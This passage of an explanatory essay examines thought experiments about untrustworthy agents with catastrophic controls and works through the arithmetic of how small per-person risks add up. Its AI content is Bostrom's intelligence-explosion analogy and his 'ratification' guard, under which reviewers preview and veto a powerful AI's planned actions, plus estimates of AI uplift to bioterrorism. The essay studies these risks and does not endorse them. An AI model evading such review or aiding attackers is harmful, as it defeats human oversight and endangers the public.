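# Unreliable agents and catastrophic controls: thought experiments in arguments about risk

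## What the thought experiments are and how the arguments run

Writers on catastrophic risk often argue from an imagined case in which an untrustworthy person has charge of a device that can cause a disaster. The person may be a child, a madman or a careless stranger, and the device may be a bomb, a launch key or just a button. More generally, an *unreliable agent* is a person, group or machine with a real chance of acting wrongly, through error, ignorance, impulse, impairment, misjudgement or malice. A *catastrophic control* is a button, key, code or technique whose use is enough to cause a catastrophe. Writers have used stories that combine the two to argue for policies as different as restrictions, safeguards, surveillance and, more recently, caution with artificial intelligence (AI).

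### Three examples

An early case comes from Plato's *Republic* (331c). Socrates is talking to Cephalus, a rich old man who values wealth mainly because it lets him die without having cheated anyone or left a debt behind. Socrates asks whether justice is then telling the truth and paying back what one has received, and he offers a counterexample. A man in his right mind leaves his weapons with a friend, goes mad, and demands them back. Socrates says everyone would admit that the friend ought not to return them, and that telling the madman nothing but the truth would be no more just. Cephalus agrees, and the definition fails. The idea was already proverbial. In a note to his translation, Paul Shorey points to an ancient saying about giving a knife to a child or a madman.

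The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses children rather than a madman. In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than people, Bostrom (2014) compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The bomb stands for an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems improve their own intelligence. Bostrom writes that a single child could put the bomb down gently, back out of the room and fetch an adult. But there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and "some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button" out of curiosity. The children cannot escape the blast, which would reach everywhere, and there is no adult to fetch. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom, introduces the image with only the bomb and its faint ticking. Adding the many triggers changes the argument, because fetching an adult is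 good advice for a single child but doesn't help a group in which any child can set off the bomb.

The philosopher Émile Torres writes about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe setback. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) imagines a world where every citizen can reach a doomsday button and asks who would press it on purpose. Torres concludes that fewer people would do so than one might suspect, because anyone who wanted extinction would have to be ready to die and want everyone else dead too. This excludes most governments and most political terrorists, whose aims require that somebody survive. Torres thinks that far more people could bring about such a disaster by accident.

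### The argument in five premises

The stories share a line of reasoning, though none of them contains the whole of it:

1. *Agent premise.* The agent has a real chance of using the control wrongly.
2. *Control premise.* One use of the control is enough for catastrophe.
3. *No-rescue premise.* Nothing between the act and the catastrophe reliably stops or reverses it.
4. *Exposure premise.* There are many agents or many occasions, so small chances add up.
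5. *Comparison premise.* The proposed remedy is better than leaving things as they are.

The control premise is about how much harm the device can do, while the no-rescue premise is about whether anything would limit that harm once the device acts. For example, a virus may be deadly enough to kill millions if it spreads unchecked, but kill few people because doctors have a vaccine ready.

Plato's case supplies little beyond the agent premise. The weapons can kill only a few people, there is one agent on one occasion, and Socrates doesn't need to estimate how likely the madman is to use them, because a single clear exception is enough to refute a definition. Bostrom's nursery supplies every premise except the comparison premise. The agents are immature, the device destroys everything, there is no shelter or adult, and many children have triggers. In the button case, Torres stipulates the control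 premise, bases the exposure premise on the number of agents, and sets out to investigate the agent premise.

Together, the agent, control and no-rescue premises show that catastrophe is possible, and roughly as probable as the wrongful act itself. If a madman has a doomsday button and has sworn to press it tonight, those premises can be enough to show that catastrophe is likely, however many other madmen there are. But most authors have in mind a situation in which any one person is quite unlikely to press the button. The conclusion that catastrophe is likely then depends on the exposure premise, which Torres uses to get from a 1 per cent chance per person to almost certain catastrophe.

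Without the comparison premise, it doesn't follow that something must be done, however likely the catastrophe is. If astronomers found an asteroid that was certain to destroy the Earth and that nobody could deflect, there would be nothing to be done. The practical conclusion can also hold when catastrophe is unlikely. A chance of one in ten thousand may be ample reason to fit a cheap cover over the button. An author arguing for a policy therefore needs the comparison premise, but can often omit the exposure premise unless they also want to show that catastrophe is likely.

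The word "something" also leaves the remedy unspecified. Some remedy may be better than the status quo even if the one this author proposes is not. For instance, a ban that drives a technology into secret workshops could leave the world worse off than either open use or a modest safeguard. Anyone defending the comparison premise therefore has to specify the remedy and state its downsides.

The stories make that requirement easy to overlook, because a bomb is of no use to a child. When the control has no good use, nothing is lost by taking it away, so the comparison premise seems to need no defense. Bostrom (2026) has since challenged the premise on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and instead proposes a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The patient has no risk-free option,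 because the disease also kills.

The simplest model in that paper runs as follows. Without superintelligence, people alive today have on average about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives an expected 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence now kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

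(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if *x* is below about 97 per cent. Most of the work here comes from the 1,400. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 years in place of 40, the same reasoning would put the ceiling at about 33 per cent.

The shift in Bostrom's position partly reflects whose interests he counts. The 2026 paper counts only those of people who already exist, whereas *Superintelligence* made reducing existential risk a moral priority from an impersonal standpoint, on which future generations count as much as the living. The paper also favours a brief pause before full deployment under many settings of its models. Still, the shift has angered people who share his earlier worry. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Both men could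 accept every detail of the children and the bomb and still disagree, because the image leaves out what people would gain from the device and whose gains count.

### Four remedies from one story

Suppose all five premises hold for some remedy. People who tell these stories have drawn four conclusions from them: keep the agent away from the control, abolish the control, improve the agent, or guard the link between the two. Guarding the link means leaving both in place and putting a safeguard between them, such as a second person who must agree or an *interlock*, a device or rule that blocks an action unless a further condition is met.

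Plato's case supports only keeping the weapons away from the agent. Socrates varies one thing, the owner's state of mind. Returning the weapons is just if he is sane and unjust if he is mad, so the fault cannot lie in the weapons. Melting them down would wrong the owner once he recovered. Polemarchus, the son of Cephalus, later grants that the deposit is still due to the madman "in a sense", which suggests that madness suspends the claim without cancelling it. Nobody in the conversation proposes curing the man, or returning the weapons with a lock or a witness attached. Keeping them from him is possible only because a sane person already holds them and can refuse to give them back.

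Bostrom's children are in that position. They cannot keep one another away from so many triggers, and no outsider can do it for them. The remaining option is to improve the agent, and Bostrom's conclusion is "a bitter determination to be as competent as we can". The preceding pages of the book explain that competence would involve working out which actions would help, building a community of well-informed donors and researchers, and making progress on the technical problem of AI safety. In context, the image is closer to a plea to grow up fast than a plea to ban the bomb, though a reader who knows only the image might take it for the latter.

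Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. On his reading, they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of a team of genetically engineered geniuses. Their plan would abolish the control for now and improve the agent in the meantime.

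In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) uses two imaginary worlds to make the case for working on the agent. In world A, nearly everyone has access to weapons that could destroy the world. In world B, there is one such weapon and a quarter of the population can reach it. World B would look safer if its inhabitants were not psychopaths and those of A peaceniks. This suggests making people more like the inhabitants of A, and Torres discusses "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs, genetic engineering or other means to increase empathy and a sense of fairness. But Torres notes that good character appears to have no connection with avoiding mistakes, so a planet of peaceniks with doomsday weapons could still blow itself up by accident. Studies do link general intelligence with fewer accidents, so Torres suggests adding cognitive enhancement. Neither intervention exists in a form that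 could make people that reliable, and even a much improved population would have to avoid accidents for as long as the weapons lasted.

Guarding the link between the agent and the controls requires less of the agent. Bostrom discusses one such guard for AI, called "ratification", in which people would preview a powerful system's planned actions before letting it act. A reviewer would have a simple veto that could be used only a few times before the whole project stopped. The system need not be perfect, and nobody has to abolish it, but the reviewer has to be able to recognise a bad plan.

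All these remedies start from whoever is standing at the button. Torres (2023) later reconsidered that starting point in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*. Torres now also asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe happened, which leads to Luke Kemp's concept of "Agents of Doom", and recommends combining this approach with the earlier one. The new question affects the choice of remedy because those who designed and installed a doomsday button may bear more of the blame than the stranger who leans on it, and keeping strangers away does nothing about the designers.

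### Why the agent is unreliable

The word "unreliable" covers people with very little in common. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells companies that human failure is not random and that different types of failure need different controls. The same is true of failures by the characters in these stories.

*Error*, in the narrow sense, is an action that the person did not intend. During the Second World War, an alarming number of B-17 bombers crashed on landing. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the switches for the landing gear and the flaps were identical and sat side by side. He put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the landing-gear lever and a wedge on the flap lever, and confusion between the two virtually disappeared, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped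 Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). More training would have been the wrong remedy. HSE observes that slips are common in well-practised tasks, where people no longer need to concentrate, and that training cannot eliminate them.

Errors caused by *ignorance* need different safeguards. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Distinctive levers could not have corrected the wrong prediction, and a second signature on the firing order would probably have changed nothing, because the second signatory would have believed the same figure. Research before the act helps against ignorance, as does a margin of safety wide enough to survive a bad forecast.

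Bostrom's curious child acts on *impulse*. A lock, a high shelf or a delay between pressing and firing works well here, because the wish to press is strong but brief and has no plan behind it. Plato's friend suffers from *impairment*, so someone needs to recognise the condition and withhold the weapons while it lasts. A permanent ban would go too far, and a safety course would not help him.

*Misjudgement* is harder to guard against, because the agent is calm and competent and thinks the act is right. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers set off depth charges near a Soviet submarine. The captain could not reach Moscow by radio, feared that the conflict had escalated, and ordered a nuclear strike. Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, talked him out of it, as Khatchadourian relates. Better-designed controls would only have helped the captain carry out his order. He needed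 a colleague with the standing to disagree. Safety regulators call this kind of failure a "mistake". *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, published by Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, defines it as doing the wrong thing while believing it to be right. HSE's main remedy is training in good procedures, which suits factories better than unrehearsed crises.

Other agents act out of *malice*. In 2000 an attacker repeatedly interfered with the sewage system in Maroochy, Australia, and caused a large spill. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Maroochy* (2025), the attacker was a disgruntled former engineer of the contractor that had installed the control system. A lock that stops a child will not stop an expert with a grudge, who may have helped to fit it. To guard against such a person, an organisation has to withdraw access when people leave and watch for intruders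 who know the system. The expertise can also be ordinary. Torres describes Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who armoured a bulldozer after a zoning dispute and, in 2004, drove it through buildings in the local town for more than two hours. Some 200 rounds of ammunition failed to stop him.

Some regulators treat malice separately from other failures. *Human factors*, from Australia's offshore energy regulator NOPSEMA, argues that sabotage is not human error, since the saboteur achieves the intended damage, and prescribes disciplinary measures for it. HSE uses the term "violations" for the many cases between sabotage and honest error in which people deliberately take shortcuts, usually with the good intention of getting the job done. For these, HSE advises writing workable rules and explaining the reasons for them. It adds that a single failure may belong to more than one type, so these categories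 are rough.

Even a rough sorting helps in assessing the agent premise, because evidence for one kind of unreliability doesn't support a remedy that suits another. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) gives an estimate that people's actions or omissions contribute to up to 80 per cent of accidents. The figure is good evidence that ordinary workers are fallible, but it is no evidence that they are dangerous by nature, so it doesn't support a recommendation for background checks. It doesn't support just telling workers to be careful either. HSE describes a farm where everyone thought it enough to "take care" around reversing vehicles, until a manure spreader crushed a worker. Mirrors on the tractor and boots that still had some grip would have reduced the risk.

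### Proving too little and proving too much

Critics of these thought experiments make two standard complaints. One is that an argument *proves too little*, meaning that its premises, even if true, support only a weaker claim than the one its author draws. For example, someone who finds the back door unlocked in the morning and concludes that a burglar came in overnight has shown only that a burglar could have come in. As Heck (2011) explains on the website AskPhilosophers, one claim is stronger than another when it implies the other but the other does not imply it. An argument that is sufficient for the weaker claim may therefore not be sufficient for the stronger one. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) makes this complaint about Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He argues that their formal arguments show that terrible outcomes are possible,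 but that these outcomes are then treated as likely in informal discussion.

An argument *proves too much* when its reasoning, if sound, would also establish something plainly false or unacceptable. *Proving Too Much* (2013), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of someone who says that one cannot be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, one cannot disbelieve in Bigfoot, because nobody can disprove his existence either. This reply shows that the original argument has a flaw without having to locate it.

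In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi distinguishes three things a critic may mean by saying that an argument proves too much. The argument may have a false premise, its form may be invalid, or it may be inconclusive, so that its premises give the conclusion some support without establishing it. In Mizrahi's best-known example, which is medieval, Anselm argued that God, as the greatest conceivable being, must exist, and Gaunilo replied that the same steps would prove the existence of a perfect island. Anyone who accepts Gaunilo's objection must conclude that Anselm's argument has a false premise or an invalid form. For a story about a button, inconclusiveness will often be the fairest charge, because most of these arguments rely on probabilities. An absurd parallel then shows that the story cannot justify the policy without further evidence, though it gives no reason to think that the stranger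 is trustworthy or the button harmless.

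## Many people with a button: how small chances add up

Most people would never press a doomsday button, so an argument that somebody will press one has to assume that many people could. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees imagines ordinary citizens having the destructive power that only the leaders of the nuclear superpowers had in the twentieth century. With "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", one person's irrationality or even error could kill everyone. Times Higher Education's *A planet on the brink of oblivion* includes the passage and Rees's caveat that such an extreme situation may be too unstable for the world ever to reach it.

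### From one finger to millions

In one version, Torres imagines 10 billion people who each have a "Doomsday App" on their phone. Nobody wants to use it, but each person has a 0.000001 per cent chance, or one in 100 million, of pressing the button by mistake. The expected number of presses is therefore 100, and the chance that nobody presses is about 4 in 10^44. This world is almost certain to be destroyed, even though everyone in it means well and is extremely careful.

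In another version, Torres gives the button to only 500 people, each of whom has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it accidentally in a decade. Adding up 500 chances of 1 per cent gives 500 per cent, which can't be a probability. It is the expected number of presses, namely five, if we imagine for a moment that the first press doesn't end the count. To get the probability of catastrophe, it is easier to start with the chance that nothing happens. One person gets through the decade without pressing with probability 0.99, two people do so with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and all 500 do so with probability

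0.99^500 ≈ 0.007.

The chance that at least one of them presses is therefore about 99.3 per cent.

If each person's chance of pressing is small and *m* is the expected number of presses, the chance that nobody presses is close to e^(−*m*). The world has a 99 per cent chance of surviving with 0.01 expected presses, 37 per cent with one, and 0.7 per cent with five, as in Torres's example. Only the product of the number of people and the chance per person matters, so reducing either by the same factor has the same effect. Giving the world a 99 per cent chance of lasting the decade would require either making each of the 500 people 500 times less likely to press, at 1 in 50,000, or taking the button away from 499 of them.

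The same multiplication applies to Torres's two worlds, one full of armed peaceniks and the other full of psychopaths, a quarter of whom can reach a weapon. Suppose that each world has 10 billion people. If each psychopath with access has a one in a million chance per year of using the weapon, there would be an average of 2,500 attempts a year. Four times as many peaceniks have access, but if each has a one in a trillion chance per year, there would be an average of only one use a century. At one in a billion, which is still extraordinarily reliable, the average would be ten a year, and the peaceniks would be doomed as well. Besides good intentions, they would need a level of care that nobody could verify in advance.

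### The half-life of a civilization

The reasoning applies to years as well as people. Some of the work on this comes from interest in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations in such a large universe. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) proposes that any species that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and will die out when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

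The physician John Sotos later turned this kind of story into a simple model, which Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, describe and extend. Let *E* be the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and let *P* be the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Sotos holds both numbers constant. One agent gets through a year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − *P*. If the agents act independently, all *E* of them get through the year with probability (1 − *P*)^*E*. The chance that civilization is still there after *y* years is then

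*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

The median survival time is the value of *y* at which this chance falls to one half. Taking logarithms gives *Ey* × ln(1 − *P*) = ln(½). When *P* is small, ln(1 − *P*) is very nearly −*P*, and ln(½) is about −0.7, so

median survival ≈ 0.7 / (*EP*).

Shovelain and Turchin consider 100 groups that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is about one in a thousand per year, so the median survival time is about 700 years. The cumulative risk reaches 10 per cent after roughly a century and 95 per cent after 3,000 years.

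Civilizations in this model disappear the way radioactive atoms decay. Half are gone after one median survival time, half of the remainder after another, and so on. After 80 of these periods, only about one in 10^24 is left, which is why Sotos thinks the model could explain why we detect no signals from other civilizations. The result for humans depends on the inputs. Sotos estimated *E* from the number of authors in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found a median survival time of decades to centuries for human civilization, even under optimistic assumptions about psychology and society.

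The evidence for *E* is much better than the evidence for *P*. We can count the people who have published on genetics, although some of them may be unable to make a pathogen that ends civilization. No release has ever ended civilization, so we can't measure how often that happens. Suppose that a million people had the means to do it. If each had a 1 in 100 million chance per year of using it, the median survival time would be about 70 years. If the chance were 1 in 10 billion, the median would be about 7,000 years. Surveys and criminal records probably couldn't distinguish between those two chances, so the formula mostly shows how sensitive survival time is to *P*, which nobody knows.

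Better inputs are available for smaller disasters. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) considers epidemics started by a lone attacker or a very small group, and draws on case studies, comparable events and expert forecasts. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a suitable virus, that fewer than one in a million of them would try in a given year, and that about a fifth of attempts would start an epidemic. These figures give a 0.15 per cent chance of such an epidemic per year, with a range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. Under Sotos's formula, the median wait is about 460 years, with a range from 50 to 3,500. Righetti's central estimate for the death toll is 2.5 million, which would not end civilization.

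Righetti then supposes that AI systems enable an extra 10 per cent of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also help attackers to plan. If nobody takes countermeasures, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000. Righetti estimates that the annual risk rises only about sevenfold, to 1 per cent, because most of the newcomers belong to groups less likely to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the estimates arrived at a similar rise, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Counting only the capable people would have overstated the increase in risk, because when a technology spreads, *P* changes along with *E*, depending on who the new people are.

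### Easy nukes

Unlike Sotos's model, in which a single agent can end civilization, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a case in which civilization falls even though no one agent can destroy it. The case starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, a metal object and some glass.

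In this imagined history, Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret. But his colleagues won't stop publishing related work unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. With Einstein's help he persuades President Roosevelt of the danger. The government could then ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, but it couldn't say why. Groups of expelled physicists would speculate about the reason. Some would work it out, and some of those would want to impress their friends by telling them. An opponent of the ban might publish the secret on principle, and scientists in other countries would discover it for themselves.

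Confiscating the ingredients would work no better. A civilization can hardly do without metal, and pieces of glass would litter the landscape for a long time. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and "folk who just want to 'see what would happen'" would destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors leave the cities and give up glass and electricity, and the authorities enforce the ban with informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. Even then, the danger would return once people relearned how to make sheet glass and electric current.

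Bostrom uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for the people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. A "Type-1 vulnerability", as he defines it, exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that these people make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, given the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which he thinks describes the present world, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone opposes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

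One homemade bomb would not devastate civilization, so the control premise is false of any single bomb. Bostrom argues that the devastation would come from hundreds of people each destroying at least one city, and he points out that they need not coordinate. The exposure premise therefore has to be stronger than it is for a doomsday button, because many people would have to act rather than one. If it took 300 ruined cities to devastate civilization, and 8 billion people could make the bomb, then at least one person in 27 million would have to use it successfully.

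Bostrom supports this by appealing to the diversity of human character. He thinks that for any act, however imprudent or immoral, some fraction of people would choose it. He also mentions malicious hackers, who have disabled cities' services for ransom and seem to have caused economic damage out of political conviction or curiosity, though he grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. This is evidence that the fraction is above zero, but it doesn't show how large it is. Still, one in 27 million is a small fraction to require. A city bomb would also appeal to more people than a doomsday button, because its user could expect plenty of survivors. The possible attackers therefore include the political terrorists whom Torres ruled out. Many of them would not want civilization to end, so "apocalyptic" is a slightly misleading name for them, even though their separate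 acts would together end it.

The harder a weapon is to make, the more damage each use has to do before it threatens civilization. Bostrom illustrates this with two scenarios that require similar effort. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to produce a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, but the world would be much more vulnerable to well-resourced terrorist groups such as al-Qaeda or Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought nuclear and biological weapons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team works for a year to make a biological agent that can kill billions when released at a single point. Bostrom thinks civilization would then probably last only a few years.

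Suppose the two worlds have the same number of teams and differ only in how much damage one success can do. In each, one team succeeds per year on average. After five years, the first world has lost parts of about five cities, while the second has only a 0.7 per cent chance of having escaped disaster, by the same calculation as for Torres's 500 people.

By contrast, Bostrom would not be very alarmed if a handful of actors could launch a nuclear first strike and only one in a million such actors would choose to. A small group is dangerous only if its members have incentives that would tempt ordinary people, such as the fear that an enemy will strike first. Bostrom leaves open whether any technology will ever make the world vulnerable in his sense, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none will. His scenario leads him to consider mass surveillance and stronger world governance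 as remedies, but it can illustrate the arithmetic well whatever one thinks of them.

### Well-meaning people who disagree

Giving many people the power to act can be dangerous even if none of them is malicious or clumsy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences, but it could also help somebody make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

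Bostrom and colleagues call the general problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when each of several people can take some action alone, and all of them want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether the action would be good. The most optimistic person then decides for the whole group, however many others choose not to act. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and imported a dozen or two. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

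The model is short. Let *V* be the true value of the action, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each person estimates *V* with some random error, and acts if the estimate comes out positive. Suppose that *V* is −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. To act wrongly, a person must overestimate the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. Someone acting alone therefore makes the right decision 84 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* people acts wrongly is

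1 − 0.84^*N*.

With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is almost exactly a half. With five it is 58 per cent. Another of the paper's examples has twenty technologically advanced countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. If cooling were a bad idea, and each country were as likely to go ahead as each person above, the chance that at least one would do so would be 97 per cent.

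None of these people is biased, since each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. The problem is that the highest estimate decides. As the group grows, the highest estimate tends to get further above the true value, while the average of independent estimates tends to get closer to it. If the same five people averaged their estimates before acting, the chance of a wrong decision would be about 1.3 per cent, far lower than for any of them alone. Background checks would not help, because all five people would pass.

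People cannot always pool their estimates. They may not know who the others are, and if they disagree about whether to reveal something dangerous, discussing it may give the secret away. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position can still become more cautious on their own, as sensible bidders do at an auction. These bidders know that the winner has often overestimated the prize, so they bid less. Similarly, someone thinking of acting alone should ask how good the action is likely to be *if everyone else has judged it to be bad*.

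In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, the best policy for a group of four is for each member to act only if they estimate the project's value at more than 1, rather than more than zero. This reduces the chance that somebody goes ahead with a project truly worth −1 from about 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. A project truly worth +1 would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time.

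A stricter rule, such as requiring everybody's consent, would block many more good projects. When five people must all approve a project truly worth +1, each wrongly rejects it 16 per cent of the time, so it goes ahead only 42 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their examples include vetoes in the United Nations Security Council and the Norse myth in which the god Baldr must stay in the underworld because one giantess refuses to weep for him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, complains that people bring up the curse "especially when they want to keep someone else from doing something". The mathematics supports them less than they might think, because it counts equally against letting one person block a project and letting one person start it.

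The model also assumes that one person's decision is final. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but points out that society often has institutions to catch such mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on to the next stage of development, because many later stages exist to find those problems. Likewise, a market economy benefits from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless, even though most of those ideas are in fact worthless. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to start cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world.

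Armstrong is challenging the button story's no-rescue premise. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, areas with little regulation, and rare but extreme risks, where society has had no chance to build protections. One of his examples is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The researchers defended it with internal reviews and general arguments about the value of knowledge. Armstrong doubts that these methods, designed for ordinary research problems, are adequate when a disastrous escape is possible. A button with no later safeguards may therefore be a fair model of that research but a poor one of drug development.

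### When the chances are linked, changing or unknown

Multiplying people's chances together, as Torres and Sotos do, is correct only if the chances are independent. Suppose Torres's 500 people all work from the same manual, which has a 1 per cent chance per decade of containing a misprint that causes every reader to press the button. Each person's chance of pressing is still 1 per cent, but either everybody presses or nobody does. The world's chance of surviving the decade rises from 0.7 per cent to 99 per cent. If there were five manuals, each with 100 readers and its own independent 1 per cent risk of a misprint, it would be 95 per cent. The world is more likely to survive when people tend to fail together, because the presses are concentrated in fewer decades and those after the first do no further damage.

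Real people's actions are linked to some extent. Laboratories copy one another's procedures, and officers in one chain of command see the same false alarm. The scientists in the unilateralist's curse may all have read the same mistaken report, in which case a fifth scientist adds much less danger than the formula suggests. Rees's word "independent" is therefore an important assumption, and an author who multiplies chances together needs some reason to think that the people involved act independently.

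People can also increase the risk by imitating one another. Bostrom expects that one homemade nuclear attack would make the idea familiar everywhere and encourage imitators. If each bomb destroys one city, imitation could turn a few attacks into hundreds. Imitation makes no difference with a doomsday machine, because nobody survives its first use.

Using an average chance for everyone can also overstate the chance that nobody presses the button. Imagine 100 people whose average chance of pressing it is 1 per cent. If they are all alike, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody presses. If 99 of them would never press it and one certainly will, the average is the same but somebody is certain to press. For a given average, a known spread between individuals always lowers the chance that nobody presses, although the effect is slight when everybody's chance is tiny. With two people at 10 per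 cent each, the chance that neither presses is 81 per cent, and with one at zero and the other at 20 per cent it is 80 per cent. But if nearly all the danger comes from one person, and whoever is in charge of safety can find out who it is, they only have to keep the button from that person.

Sotos's assumption that *E* and *P* stay constant is also doubtful. Shovelain and Turchin object that technologies get cheaper, so more people can use them over time. If their 100 groups, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, doubled in number every two years, the median survival time would fall from about 700 years to 16. The cumulative risk would be only 10 per cent after the first decade or so, but would pass 95 per cent about ten years later, which fits their prediction of a "dangerous decade". Making every group ten times safer would delay the median by less than seven years, because a little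 more than three doublings would cancel the improvement.

That calculation assumes that access keeps doubling whatever happens and that newcomers are as dangerous as the first groups. Righetti's estimates cast doubt on the second assumption. On the first, Shovelain and Turchin suggest that smaller catastrophes might halt technological progress before a larger one became possible. This may be one way to understand Rees's remark about instability. A world must pass through thousands of fingers on the button before it reaches millions, and it may suffer a disaster or change course at that point.

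A possible catastrophe isn't bound to happen eventually if its chance shrinks fast enough. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first decade and halves in every later decade, as people learn and add safeguards. The chance of surviving forever is then about 81 per cent. At a constant 10 per cent per decade, it would be zero, and the median survival time would be about 66 years. Someone who argues from many occasions, rather than many people, therefore has to explain why later occasions will be as dangerous as earlier ones.

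The most important assumption may be that anybody knows *P*. Suppose that a million people have the button for ten years. If each is known to have a one in a million chance per year of pressing it, the expected number of presses is ten, and the chance of survival is about 0.005 per cent. Now suppose that *P* is the same for everyone but equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average value of *P* is still one in a million. But the world certainly survives if *P* is zero and almost certainly does not if *P* is two in a million, so the overall chance of survival is about 50 per cent, roughly 10,000 times higher than before.

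This differs from the spread between individuals because the uncertainty is shared. Nobody knows what people in general are like, and if one person is safe, everyone is. There may therefore be no dangerous people at all, whereas a known mixture of safe and dangerous people definitely includes some.

Researchers have found the same error in estimates of how many alien civilizations exist. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains it with a coin toss in which heads means there are a great many civilizations and tails means there are none. The average of the two possibilities is a large number, but an empty sky is no paradox, because the coin may have landed tails. The probability of each outcome matters here, and the average doesn't show it. An author makes the same error by choosing a single best guess for *P* and raising the corresponding chance of survival to the power of a million.

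The example with the million people is extreme, since it allows *P* to be exactly zero. If the low value were one in 100 million instead, the chance of surviving ten years would be about 45 per cent, but the chance of surviving several centuries would fall towards zero. And a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years would still be ample reason to act. Uncertainty about *P* is a much stronger reason to avoid calling catastrophe "almost certain" than to think people are safe.

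Uncertainty about *P* also affects what people can learn from surviving. If *P* is known to be one in a million, a world that gets through ten years has been very lucky, and its next ten years are just as dangerous. If *P* might be zero, getting through ten years is strong evidence that it is, and the survivors can reasonably expect the next ten to be safe. People who draw different conclusions from the decades without nuclear war since 1945 may therefore disagree about how uncertain *P* was to begin with.

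## What the button assumes about control

Multiplying many people's small chances of pressing a button gives the chance of catastrophe only if every press causes one. Real devices jam, take time to work, do less damage than expected, and usually have other people nearby. The thought experiment assumes a button with none of these limitations.

### A perfect machine

Someone who writes that a madman has a doomsday button usually takes five things for granted:

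1. One act is enough.
2. The effect is certain and immediate.
3. Nobody can undo it.
4. Nobody else can intervene.
5. The device obeys whoever presses it.

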